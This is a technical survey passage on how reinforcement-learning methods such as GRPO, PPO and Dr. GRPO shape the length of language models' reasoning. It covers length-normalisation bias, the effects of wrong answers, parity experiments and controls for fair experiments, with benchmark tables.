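When the loss for each response is divided by the response's length, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets a fifth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 200 tokens gets. This favours longer wrong responses and shorter correct ones. The policy gradient itself doesn't divide by length, so every token would get the full advantage.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that a longer response also has more tokens contributing to the loss, so its total weight need not be smaller. But the choice between a short and a long solution may depend on one early token, and dividing the loss by response length weakens the update to that token. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, for two correct responses with different first tokens, GRPO generally reinforces the first token of the shorter response more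 strongly under similar conditions.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so it can favour the shorter of two equally reliable solutions. An experiment that used GRPO could therefore find a preference for efficiency that comes entirely from this division.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both methods. Responses grew under both as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this further growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. The division therefore explains only part of the growth.

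It is less clear how much dividing by response length contributed to the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not include that division. The training code may have included it anyway, since Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula also omits it.

The size of the effect depends on the balance between right and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel in a typical GRPO update, and that the bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. A harder training set produces a larger share of wrong answers. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), this favors longer responses until the model solves most of the problems.

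### Pressure from wrong answers

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to failure more generally. They analyse PPO, which uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward from each partial response. A setting called λ determines how far back the final reward's influence reaches. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the final reward influences a token 100 places before the end only 0.6% as much as it influences the last token.

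If R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction, and T is the response length, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ))

For a reward of R = −0.5, the loss is 0.05 for a wrong response of 200 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that minimising the loss favours long responses when answers are wrong and short ones when they are right.

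The formula alone does not prove this, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens the model has already sampled and cannot lengthen a finished response. A more convincing reason is that a small λ concentrates the penalty near the end of the response. Training on a wrong answer then mainly lowers the probability of stopping where the model did, while training on a correct answer raises it.

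Experiments by Fatemi and colleagues fit this account. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved, its responses grew longer. On problems it initially solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time, its responses became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO.

They then used PPO on just eight mathematics problems to train two smaller Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

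| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

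Responses became much shorter, but accuracy fell slightly in all six comparisons on the mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose only because of gains on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Fatemi and colleagues had also chosen versions of the models that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy. A response without a boxed answer earned −1, so the reward penalised any response that reached the token limit before answering.

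A drift penalty can also shorten responses. When GRPO trains on problems that the model never solves, only this penalty still influences training. In one such run with Fatemi and colleagues' smaller model, responses fell to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses had a smaller penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* warns of a similar effect in PPO, where the penalty adds up over the tokens of a response.

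### When long solutions succeed more often

Responses can also grow because longer solutions work better. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the pretraining examples showed the running result after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned the long procedure but not how to compute the parity in one step, so when it answered immediately, it guessed and was right half the time.

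Suppose a model uses the long procedure with probability p and always succeeds when it does. If each round of training imitates only the model's correct responses, the next probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long response therefore double in every round. Starting from p = 0.25, the probability rises to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73. Once it exceeds one third, greedy decoding switches from guessing to the long procedure. Starting from p = 0.01, the switch takes only six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model, with a reward that checks the whole chain of thought.

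In experiments with Transformers, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100% while responses grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO produced this result even when the reward depended only on the final answer. After supervised training in which only 5% of solutions included reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B also wrote longer responses as it improved on school mathematics problems.

In this case, selection by success rate is enough to explain the growth. The short response fails half the time, so it is not an efficient solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proves a related result for GRPO with large groups. The expected advantage of a sound chain of thought is proportional to α − β, where α and β are the probabilities that sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer. The expected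 advantage is therefore zero when the two probabilities are equal.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Responses can grow longer even on problems that a model already solves every time, where a higher success rate cannot explain the growth. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked such problems during GRPO training. All sampled responses to them were correct at the start, so they contributed nothing to the update, but responses to them still became longer on both training and test problems.

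Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more common on both easy and hard problems. Wu and colleagues conclude that hard problems teach the model to reconsider its work, and that the habit spreads to easy problems because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. This is plausible, although the evidence is a correlation. If they are right, shared parameters can also spread unnecessary steps, just as they spread the forward step to every vertex in the graph task.

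To counteract this, Wu and colleagues cut off unusually long responses, but only when every response in the group is correct. The limit is the group's mean length plus three standard deviations. If the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, the limit is 1,600. A response whose answer is cut off no longer earns the reward.

The next table gives their results for the 7B model from the family that Fatemi and colleagues trained. Both trained versions also had a fixed token limit.

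| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1% | 13,088 | 92.2% | 4,026 |
| Trained with a 4,000-token limit | 54.8% | 2,958 | 93.4% | 1,008 |
| Trained with an 8,000-token limit | 62.6% | 4,903 | 94.3% | 1,293 |

With the tighter limit, the model was about as accurate on AIME as before and used 77% fewer tokens. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but removing it took explicit pressure.

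### Length without a reward for brevity

Without such pressure, responses have become longer in some cases and shorter in others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became longer during training, but in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response became shorter as Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B trained. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO training on questions about audio reduced responses to almost nothing, which the paper describes as a shortcut to poorly reasoned answers.

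Training methods can change response length even when the reward stays the same. *SortedRL* (2026) trained models on their short responses first, and at comparable validation performance these models wrote longer responses than the baseline. Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) changed how training divides credit for a correct answer among these passes, which led to substantially shorter responses than GRPO. A difference in length between two models is therefore weak evidence of a general bias in policy gradient.

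### What an experiment must hold fixed

An experiment can attribute shorter reasoning to implicit bias only if the short and long procedures are equally reliable and the base models initially favour different ones. Equal overall accuracy does not establish equal reliability, because one procedure may still succeed more often than the other within the same model. Researchers could measure each procedure's success rate by letting the model finish partial responses, as Chen and colleagues do, and repeat the measurement during training.

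The reward and the update must also treat the two procedures alike. Training should use no discount, length penalty, drift penalty or entropy bonus, and the token limit should be so high that almost no response reaches it. The loss should not divide by response length, and PPO should use λ = 1. Every run should use the same problems in the same order, with the same number of updates.

Average length can also be misleading. Suppose a model solves ten easy problems in 200 tokens each, then learns to solve ten hard ones in 1,000 tokens each. Its correct responses now average 600 tokens, although its solutions to the easy problems have not changed. The comparison should use the same problems before and after training. It should also count steps as well as tokens, because a model that merely stops writing "wait" uses fewer tokens to carry out the same procedure.
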